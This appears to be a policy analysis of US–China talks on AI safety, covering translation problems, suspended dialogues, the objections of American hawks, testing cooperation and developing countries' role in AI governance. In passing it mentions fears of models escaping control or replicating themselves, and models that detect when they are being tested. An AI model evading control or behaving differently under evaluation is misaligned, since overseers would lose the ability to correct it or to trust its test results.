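At the September summit, Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and pointed to the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi called for AI to stay under human control. In Shenzhen two months later, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), but Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews.

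The two countries also disagree about who should take part. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, according to China News Service (2026). Sun and Zhang wanted a system under the United Nations with universal participation, which is roughly what the Trump administration wants to avoid.

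This disagreement matters less than it seems for most of the topics in the dialogue, because two countries can set up an incident channel or exchange testing methods without a global regulator. Xi's appeals for coordination have also committed him to little so far, because they include no specific duties for Chinese companies.

Trump's reluctance to regulate at home is the larger difficulty. Bessent can describe what American companies do voluntarily, but he can't promise that they will continue, and the US has no federal register of AI models to compare with China's. A Chinese delegation could reasonably ask why it should make commitments for its companies if the American side can't do the same.

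### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both. In official Chinese usage it also covers political stability, so "AI *anquan*" can refer to a model that escapes its developer's control, a stolen model, or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

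"Controllable" causes similar trouble. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American safety researcher would understand this as AI that people can correct or switch off. But Kimmel warns that such words can also refer to protecting a country's technology from foreign threats. Chinese policy on chips and software often uses "controllable" to describe products that don't depend on foreign suppliers.

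| Term | Narrower meaning | Broader or different meaning | A question that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or secure (*anquan*) | The model causes no accidents and gives attackers no help | It also poses no threat to social or political order | Does a model fail if its only fault is political criticism? |
| Controllable (*kekong*) | People can correct the model or stop it | The country can build and run it without foreign suppliers | Is an American model with a reliable off switch controllable? |
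| Malicious use | Crimes such as cyberattacks or making weapons | Possibly also political organising that a government forbids | Does planning a peaceful protest with a chatbot count? |
| Super intelligence | A system far more capable than any human | Any AI, as in current American official documents | Can an ordinary chatbot cause an "SI incident"? |

The last term shows that the United States also adds to the confusion. Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official US language, so the chip rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors".

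Kimmel thinks an agreement means little if the two sides define its terms differently. This is true of a treaty, where a government may later use its own definition to avoid an obligation. Different definitions matter less in a technical meeting, where specialists can discuss a specific case instead of the term, such as a model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent.

Sun and Zhang offer a way to sort topics before a US–China meeting. They divide AI security into "technological safety", which covers faults in the model such as bias and vulnerabilities, and "application security", which covers misuse, military use and effects on society. The first category would be fairly familiar to an American engineer. The second includes both terrorism and unemployment, so the two sides would have to divide it further.

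### Talks that stop over something else

A dialogue can also fail for reasons unrelated to its subject. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, along with talks on climate change, as Kimmel recalls. China had earlier pulled back from contact after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and after a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001.

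The climate talks are probably the closest parallel to AI. Climate change harms both countries whatever happens in Taiwan, yet China suspended the talks. The two governments agreed to resume them that November, while military talks did not resume until late 2023. An interruption of several months is short for climate policy but long for AI, where a company can release a new frontier model in that time.

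The November 2026 summit was more encouraging. It went ahead despite the chip rule and a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy's relationship with the head of Nvidia, which Beijing denied. Both leaders clearly wanted good relations. But Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A dialogue that has to continue after they leave office cannot safely rely on this personal relationship.

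Two deadlines in early 2027 will test the arrangement of having trade officials lead the AI dialogue. The trade truce expires on 10 January unless the two sides extend it again. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If either deadline leads to a new round of penalties, the same officials will be fighting over them.

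*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making talks a habit before a crisis comes. Regular talks are easier to keep up at a low level. The leaders could agree in advance to keep the incident channel open when other contacts stop, although China's failure to answer the phone in 2023 is a reason to doubt such a promise. Unofficial talks are likely to last longer than official ones. Sun and Zhang suggest using unofficial talks to prepare and review official sessions, which would also keep the specialists in touch during a suspension.

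### A promise about intent

When Xi visited Washington in 2015, the two countries agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of helping its own companies compete. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

This wording would have required an accuser to prove that somebody stole the information through a computer network, that a government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. Investigators can sometimes establish the theft from technical traces. The other two points depend on what officials knew and wanted, which only people working for the accused government could confirm.

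The 2026 accusation of distillation against Chinese AI companies shows how little the agreement would settle today. Even if Washington proved that Chinese officials knew about the distillation, that would not prove they supported it. China would also deny that distillation is theft. Lawyers could argue about both points for years without any company changing its behaviour.

The lesson for AI is to promise things that the other side can observe. A pledge not to misuse AI for hostile purposes would repeat the mistake of 2015. A pledge to answer messages on the incident channel within two hours is less impressive, but each government could see whether the other had kept it. Declarations of training compute can be only partly checked, because a government can count large data centres from outside but can't easily see what the chips are doing.

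### Trade officials without the experts

Bessent and He Lifeng have access to their leaders, but most of the people who understand frontier models work in companies, universities and research institutes. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever the officials agree, and Lim and Kok say the private sector is missing from the talks. Experts do already meet unofficially. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West.

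It would be awkward to invite the Chinese developers with the most relevant experience into official talks. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, all of which American agencies accused in September. An American official who discussed testing with Moonshot's engineers would have to explain the meeting to Congress. Chinese laboratories might well hesitate to show their results to CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls.

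Companies also have their own interests. An American developer would welcome new regulations on its Chinese competitors, and a Chinese developer would like more chips.

Advisers outside the room could get around much of this. Kimmel suggests seeking public comments, from which Washington could learn which safety efforts would fail without China and which practices the industry would support. Sun and Zhang propose that the governments authorise unofficial talks before an official session. A trade official could then arrive with a short technical paper that experts from both countries had already discussed, and would need to understand it only well enough to approve it.

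### The case against talking

American hawks, who see China itself as the main danger from AI, doubt that better experts or clearer language would help. If they are right, making Chinese models more reliable could be harmful, because a reliable model would be more useful to the Chinese army than an unpredictable one. Both countries want to prevent accidents, but they are still in conflict over who will have the more powerful technology.

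The hawks also think that time favours China. In their view, Kimmel writes, China has little reason to give anything up in direct talks, and long negotiations delay changes to arrangements that suit it. Officials preparing for a summit have a reason to put off any measure that might spoil it. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace Biden's global chip rule, but did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times. A delay of a year and a half is very valuable to China when its leading models are only months behind America's.

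Talks can also leak information. Even if delegates exchange no documents, the other side can learn what worries them from their questions and may infer what they have found from what they avoid discussing. China may have more to learn than the United States, because Chinese developers publish many of their models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

Finally, a dialogue gives China credit it may not deserve. Xi can present his country as a responsible power and point to the talks when other governments propose binding rules. Hawks doubt that China has earned this credit, citing its slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, the distillation of American models, and the spread of Chinese open-weight models with authoritarian values. They argue that an empty agreement is worse than none because it persuades Americans that somebody has dealt with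 the problem.

### What the former officials reply

Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends talks on the hawks' own terms, as self-preservation. At an event that Chow reported on, she said that Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures, by talking. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding, let alone exploiting, China's vulnerabilities.

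Her point about visibility is strong. American analysts who download a Chinese model still can't learn from its weights what the government plans to do with it or which failures frighten the officials in charge. If Chinese delegates keep returning to runaway agents in the talks, for example, that suggests they have seen something worrying in their own tests. But the argument is awkward for diplomacy because it treats the dialogue as a form of intelligence gathering.

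The hawks' argument about time is weaker after November, when the United States issued its most important chip rule of the year three days before a summit. The department that leads the dialogue helped write the rule. The dialogue did not prevent the rule, whatever delayed it until then. Negotiating limits on American AI could delay the United States, as hawks fear, but exchanging information leaves both sides free to develop models and impose controls.

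Kimmel accepts many of the hawks' complaints but doesn't think they make cooperation pointless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks, accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and concentrate on risks that threaten both countries. That division seems right, but it requires Washington to stop any exchange that produces nothing, and neither government has said how it would judge that. A simple test would be whether, after two or three sessions, the channel has designated contacts and an agreed definition of an incident.

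The hardest objection to answer is that dialogue would give China prestige. Any serious dialogue will give China some prestige, and the United States will gain some too. Whether China's gain is acceptable depends on what the talks produce, which is a reason to prefer small, checkable results over grand statements.

### Which practices suffer most?

The obstacles affect thresholds, registration and testing differently:

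| Obstacle | Hits hardest | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Compute thresholds | A list of chips would help Washington enforce the controls |
| Distillation | Testing | A tester can look like a distiller, and several of the best Chinese developers stand accused |
| Suspicion of containment | Compute thresholds | A duty based on size may reach Chinese companies just as they catch up |
| American reluctance to regulate | Registration | Washington has no general federal register to bring to the talks |
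| Different meanings of *anquan* | Testing | The two sides may disagree about which answers count as failures |
| Suspended talks | Testing | Weapons-related tests need officials, while lawyers can compare published rules without them |
| Unenforceable promises | Compute thresholds | Outsiders can't easily see what declared chips are doing |
| Missing experts | Testing | Trade officials can't judge a test method on their own |

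Compute thresholds face the obstacles that are hardest to overcome, because the two countries are in conflict over chips. An exchange on how to count compute could still work, particularly among scholars, but the November rule has made any declaration of chips much less likely. A Chinese company that reported its foreign data centres would be giving the US Commerce Department a list of places to inspect.

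Model registration faces the fewest obstacles. Lawyers can read each other's rules without access to chips or secret models, and without much trust. Differences over *anquan* ("safety" or "security") would come up, since China's filing system polices political content, but the exchange would cover those differences rather than stop because of them. The exchange's main limitation is that a better registration form does not make a model less dangerous.

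Testing faces more obstacles than compute thresholds or model registration, but testers can avoid most of them by starting with a harmless task on an open-weight model. They would not need an account with an American company, which might suspect them of distilling its model. Nor would they need more chips than each laboratory already has, or an agreement about political content. University researchers could run such a comparison even while official talks were suspended. They would face the remaining obstacles only when they wanted to test for weapons risks or include a closed American model, and by then the two governments would have some shared results to discuss.

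## What have experts from the global north and south contributed?

Researchers at a small number of institutions drew up much of the present agenda, and they could also start comparing tests without waiting for officials. Siddiqui and seven colleagues all list British or American affiliations on their study. Those affiliations show where the jobs in this field are, not where the researchers come from. The study compared documents only from the United States and China, so it can't show whether a topic that suits those two countries would also suit Kenya or Brazil.

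Some of the same people also contributed to several of these works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Siddiqui as a contributor from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known dialogue between Chinese and Western AI scientists. It also lists Kristy Loke, who also co-wrote the Oxford study, and Ben Bucknall, who led the work on cooperation between rivals. People who organise unofficial talks will naturally see uses for them, so the study's support for Track II deserves a little caution.

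### Who takes part in the unofficial talks?

Kimmel, writing in ChinaTalk, cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial dialogues between China and "the West". Some of these may involve Europeans rather than Americans, and the count excludes any talks between China and non-Western countries such as India. IAPS distinguishes Track II talks from "track 1.5" talks, which are also unofficial but include some government officials.

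The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University brings together American and Chinese security experts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, reports that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue and that neither government does. The dialogue's most useful product is probably a glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. It could help negotiators with terms such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

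The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) gather senior scientists for a few days, usually to try to agree on a public statement. Since October 2023 they have met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The Beijing statement contains the red lines on replication, weapons and other dangers.

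Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. No government has yet signed an AI treaty that grew out of IDAIS, so the comparison is still mostly aspirational. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* introduces the Venice statement as the work of "Western and Chinese scientists", a narrower group than the title suggests.

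The Safe AI Forum has also begun to work on law. In March 2026 its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the United States and China regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus. The Oxford team had recommended much the same comparison a year earlier.

Several of the leading Chinese institutions in the dialogue belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to Carnegie Endowment. Its members include CAICT, which has direct government ties. These institutions can easily get their advice to officials, but according to China Focus, Western colleagues can't always tell whether a view is independent or official. American participants are more clearly independent, but they mostly work apart from the people who brief Congress on AI strategy. For example,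 there is no procedure for sending the glossary's definitions to NIST.

A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that experts in IDAIS and the Track II dialogues have already discussed many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacle now is political. It asks the United States not to repeat what it did in November, when it added new sanctions just before a round of talks. The argument seems right about misuse, where experts largely agree, but is less convincing about verification, because nobody can yet see what a rival is running on its chips.

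### Contributions to the US–China talks from other countries

Experts from third countries have contributed little directly to the US–China agenda, and most of those who have contributed work in rich countries. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are in Canada, and Britain and Italy have hosted IDAIS. Texts in which African or Latin American experts propose topics for the two governments to discuss are hard to find. This may partly reflect the languages and outlets that researchers in the field read, but forum organizers also rarely ask these experts for proposals.

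Southeast Asia has played a somewhat larger part. Thailand hosted talks between American and Chinese experts in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), although hosting does not give a country a say in the agenda. Manoj Harjani has contributed more directly, as one of the few experts in the region to have publicly assessed whether the incident channel could work.

Singapore's government has done the most to bring US and Chinese experts together. Singapore is rich but belongs to the Group of 77, the main UN bloc of developing countries, and the US and Chinese governments are both willing to send people to its meetings. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced a first list of research priorities, with 88 signatories from 11 countries. A second conference followed on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the new list,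 including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese organisations Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT.

This is the closest thing to three-way talks, and it covers similar topics to the official dialogue. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, studies of how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They argue that agreeing on research priorities benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. But the contributors took part as individuals, and a list of research priorities doesn't require anyone to change a rule.

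India had at least two contributors, Abhishek Aggarwal of its Ministry of Electronics and IT and Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab. No African or Latin American government or university appears on the list.

### The worldwide bodies

Developing countries are much better represented in global processes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI, as governments requested at Bletchley Park. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The table compares the group behind the report and the UN panel with the committee that steered the Singapore list.

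| Region | Safety report: countries and organisations named as nominating advisers | UN scientific panel: members by country | Singapore list: steering committee by institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Elsewhere, including international organisations | 21 | 20 | 2 |
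| Total | 32 | 40 | 14 |

The advisers to the safety report come from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia, but they gave only technical feedback and did not write the text. Among the institutions listed for the writers, Concordia AI in Beijing seems to be the only one outside Europe and North America. The named countries do not include the United States, although American universities employ many of the writers. Bengio and colleagues also had senior advisers from Brazil and Chile, Teresa Ludermir and Alvaro Soto, and reviewers from the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

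Members of the UN panel write their own report, so the sixteen from Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia have more influence over the result. They include Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda, and Balaraman Ravindran, who founded the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chairs the panel with Bengio. The panel's list gives each member's country but not their employer, while the Oxford study gives affiliations but not countries.

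The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly approved the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI.

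The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as chairs. All 193 UN member states could take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion held afterwards. More than one participant in that discussion called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of the global south to shape AI governance, while others found the talk at the Dialogue abstract. The UN General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

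The mandate of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The UN process therefore can't replace US–China talks on the subjects where a mistake by either country would be most dangerous, such as AI in nuclear command.

Countries between the two powers had another chance to be heard at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. At one session, participants looked for practical steps that middle powers could take to close a "coordination gap" in frontier AI safety. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, stressed the need for institutions to keep the discussion going, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. At another session, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo joined Bengio in arguing for shared standards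 instead of barriers based on national sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Both sessions contributed to a worldwide discussion and did not set out to advise the American and Chinese negotiators.

### Access, capacity and catastrophe

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, most directly expresses the view of many developing countries that AI is "first and foremost a development issue". It warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign systems, including some that companies trained on those countries' own national data.

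According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues estimate that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

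Americans and Chinese in the bilateral talks start from a different fear, that a very capable model could help with a biological attack or escape control. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The published ranking therefore shows a split between governments and other groups, such as companies, scholars and campaigners, but not one between rich countries worried about catastrophe and poor countries worried about access.

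Experts from the global south have raised concerns about safety as well as access to AI. Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high" (UN News, 2026). After the Geneva meeting, the Global Network Initiative and National Law University Delhi held a session with many participants from developing countries, described in *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026). *Governing AI Together*, also from the Global Network Initiative, lists priorities including finance, which participants considered the largest and least-discussed part of the gap, and the ability to run AI in a country's own languages. The priorities also include agreed red lines and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable.

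Safety also depends on capacity. A health ministry that can't test a model can do little with a warning about it, and the UN panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is why the panel defines the AI divide as a matter of influence as well as access. A moderator in Geneva made a similar point, saying that "access without agency is dependence" (Global Network Initiative). The Global Dialogue's co-chairs also call for developing countries to gain the means to shape and govern AI, in the summary discussed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

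Governments still have to divide money between the two aims. A government that spends its budget on a data centre has less for people who can test models, and a data centre is easier to show to voters. Training testers would serve both aims and cost far less than building a frontier model.

### Are open-weight models a benefit or a hazard?

Open-weight models matter more to countries that can't build a frontier model. A university in Nairobi can download one, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it even if relations with the supplier's government deteriorate. That last advantage became clearer in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models. Several members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, now want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some companies have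 turned to Chinese models because American ones were harder to get or more expensive.

In the foreword to the safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that "responsible openness" of models and fair access to compute and data are essential for India and the global south. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported. He also said that keeping human judgement and control over AI was the top priority.

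Casper and Mindermann, by contrast, point to the risks of open-weight models. Published weights cannot be recalled, and the best open-weight models are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A country with weak cyber defences has particular reason to worry, because attackers can download the same models that its universities use.

The Hugging Face break-in supports both views. According to Tsinghua CISS, the open-weight model that helped defenders came from Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.AI. But attackers also want a model that doesn't refuse their requests.

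A US–China agreement to stop publishing powerful model weights would most burden countries that had no part in it. A less restrictive option is for developers to filter weapons-related material out of the training data, which Casper and Mindermann describe as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. Developers can also retrain a model for harm themselves before publishing it, to see how dangerous it becomes. Both measures would leave most models available to the university in Nairobi, though filtering would do little against cyberattacks, because attack and defence require the same knowledge of software.

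### Will two powers set the rules for everyone?

The South Centre insists that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how to govern AI. But American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so a US–China agreement on testing them would in effect apply to most people who use AI.

The US–China incident channel might leave third countries uninformed. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered an Australian government service, and nothing in the US–China agreement would require either government to warn a third country in such a case. If the two sides define a serious incident only by its danger to themselves, a failure in Jakarta or Lagos might not count. They could easily fix this by agreeing to tell any affected country what they tell each other, except for military and technical secrets.

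But ruling out private US–China talks wouldn't help smaller countries either. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model. A bilateral agreement that other countries can join later may be the fastest route, provided the two governments publish enough of it for others to judge.

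Smaller states also struggle to keep up with the number of meetings. Within about six weeks in summer 2026, the G7, the UN, the International Telecommunication Union and China each held a major event on AI. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, wanted it to invest in capacity so that a fragmented system does not overwhelm developing countries. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist can't follow all these processes, and may have to accept texts that larger delegations wrote.

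### China's claim to speak for the global south

China counts itself as a developing country and usually joins the Group of 77 in UN statements, the only leading AI power to do so. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's delegate urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Governments also ranked capacity-building first in the Geneva consultations, so China's view on this point is widely shared.

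China has also built an organisation around the idea, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories reportedly include Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Cuba, Laos, Russia, Belarus and Serbia (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The next day Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.

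China's offer is attractive because countries have few alternatives. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a bet on countries that can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. She thinks it is stronger than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but wants to see more countries join before she takes it seriously. The free models are probably worth more than the training, because dividing the 5,000 training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77 would give each country seven or eight a year.

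WAICO's membership is a weak basis for claiming to represent the global south. Even if all 29 signatories were developing countries, they would amount to about a fifth of the Group of 77. Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noticed how few signatories were African, and thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. Governments can also join both sides. Kazakhstan reportedly helped found WAICO only weeks after joining Pax Silica.

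China's interests also differ from those of the countries it speaks for. Its share of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers is greater than that of all other countries combined, excluding the United States. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan of DigiChina argues that China's economic power weakens its claim to belong to the developing world. She also doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity above its political preferences. For example, she thinks it would be unlikely to support Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data. Schaefer adds that free Chinese models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

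China has not kept its own technology entirely open either. In October, *AI Safety in China* examined new Chinese export controls on AI and concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. There may be good reasons for the controls, but they weaken the complaint that only Washington restricts other countries' access to technology.

Graylin thinks WAICO's critics are right that China intends to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN process produces anything binding. But he thinks supporters are right about the substance, because WAICO's programme closely matches the UN secretary-general's proposed fund for AI skills, data and computing. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status. The Trump administration objects to global governance, so it is unlikely to agree, but it could accept something narrower.

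China Focus suggests that Americans and Chinese should work together to build the capacity to govern AI in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Chinese contacts also told Graylin they were willing to invest jointly in AI infrastructure there. In a much smaller first project, testers from both countries could help an institute in Nairobi or Jakarta examine one American and one Chinese open-weight model in local languages, where a model's safety training may be weaker. The institute would keep the skills, and could tell both governments about failures their own testers had missed.
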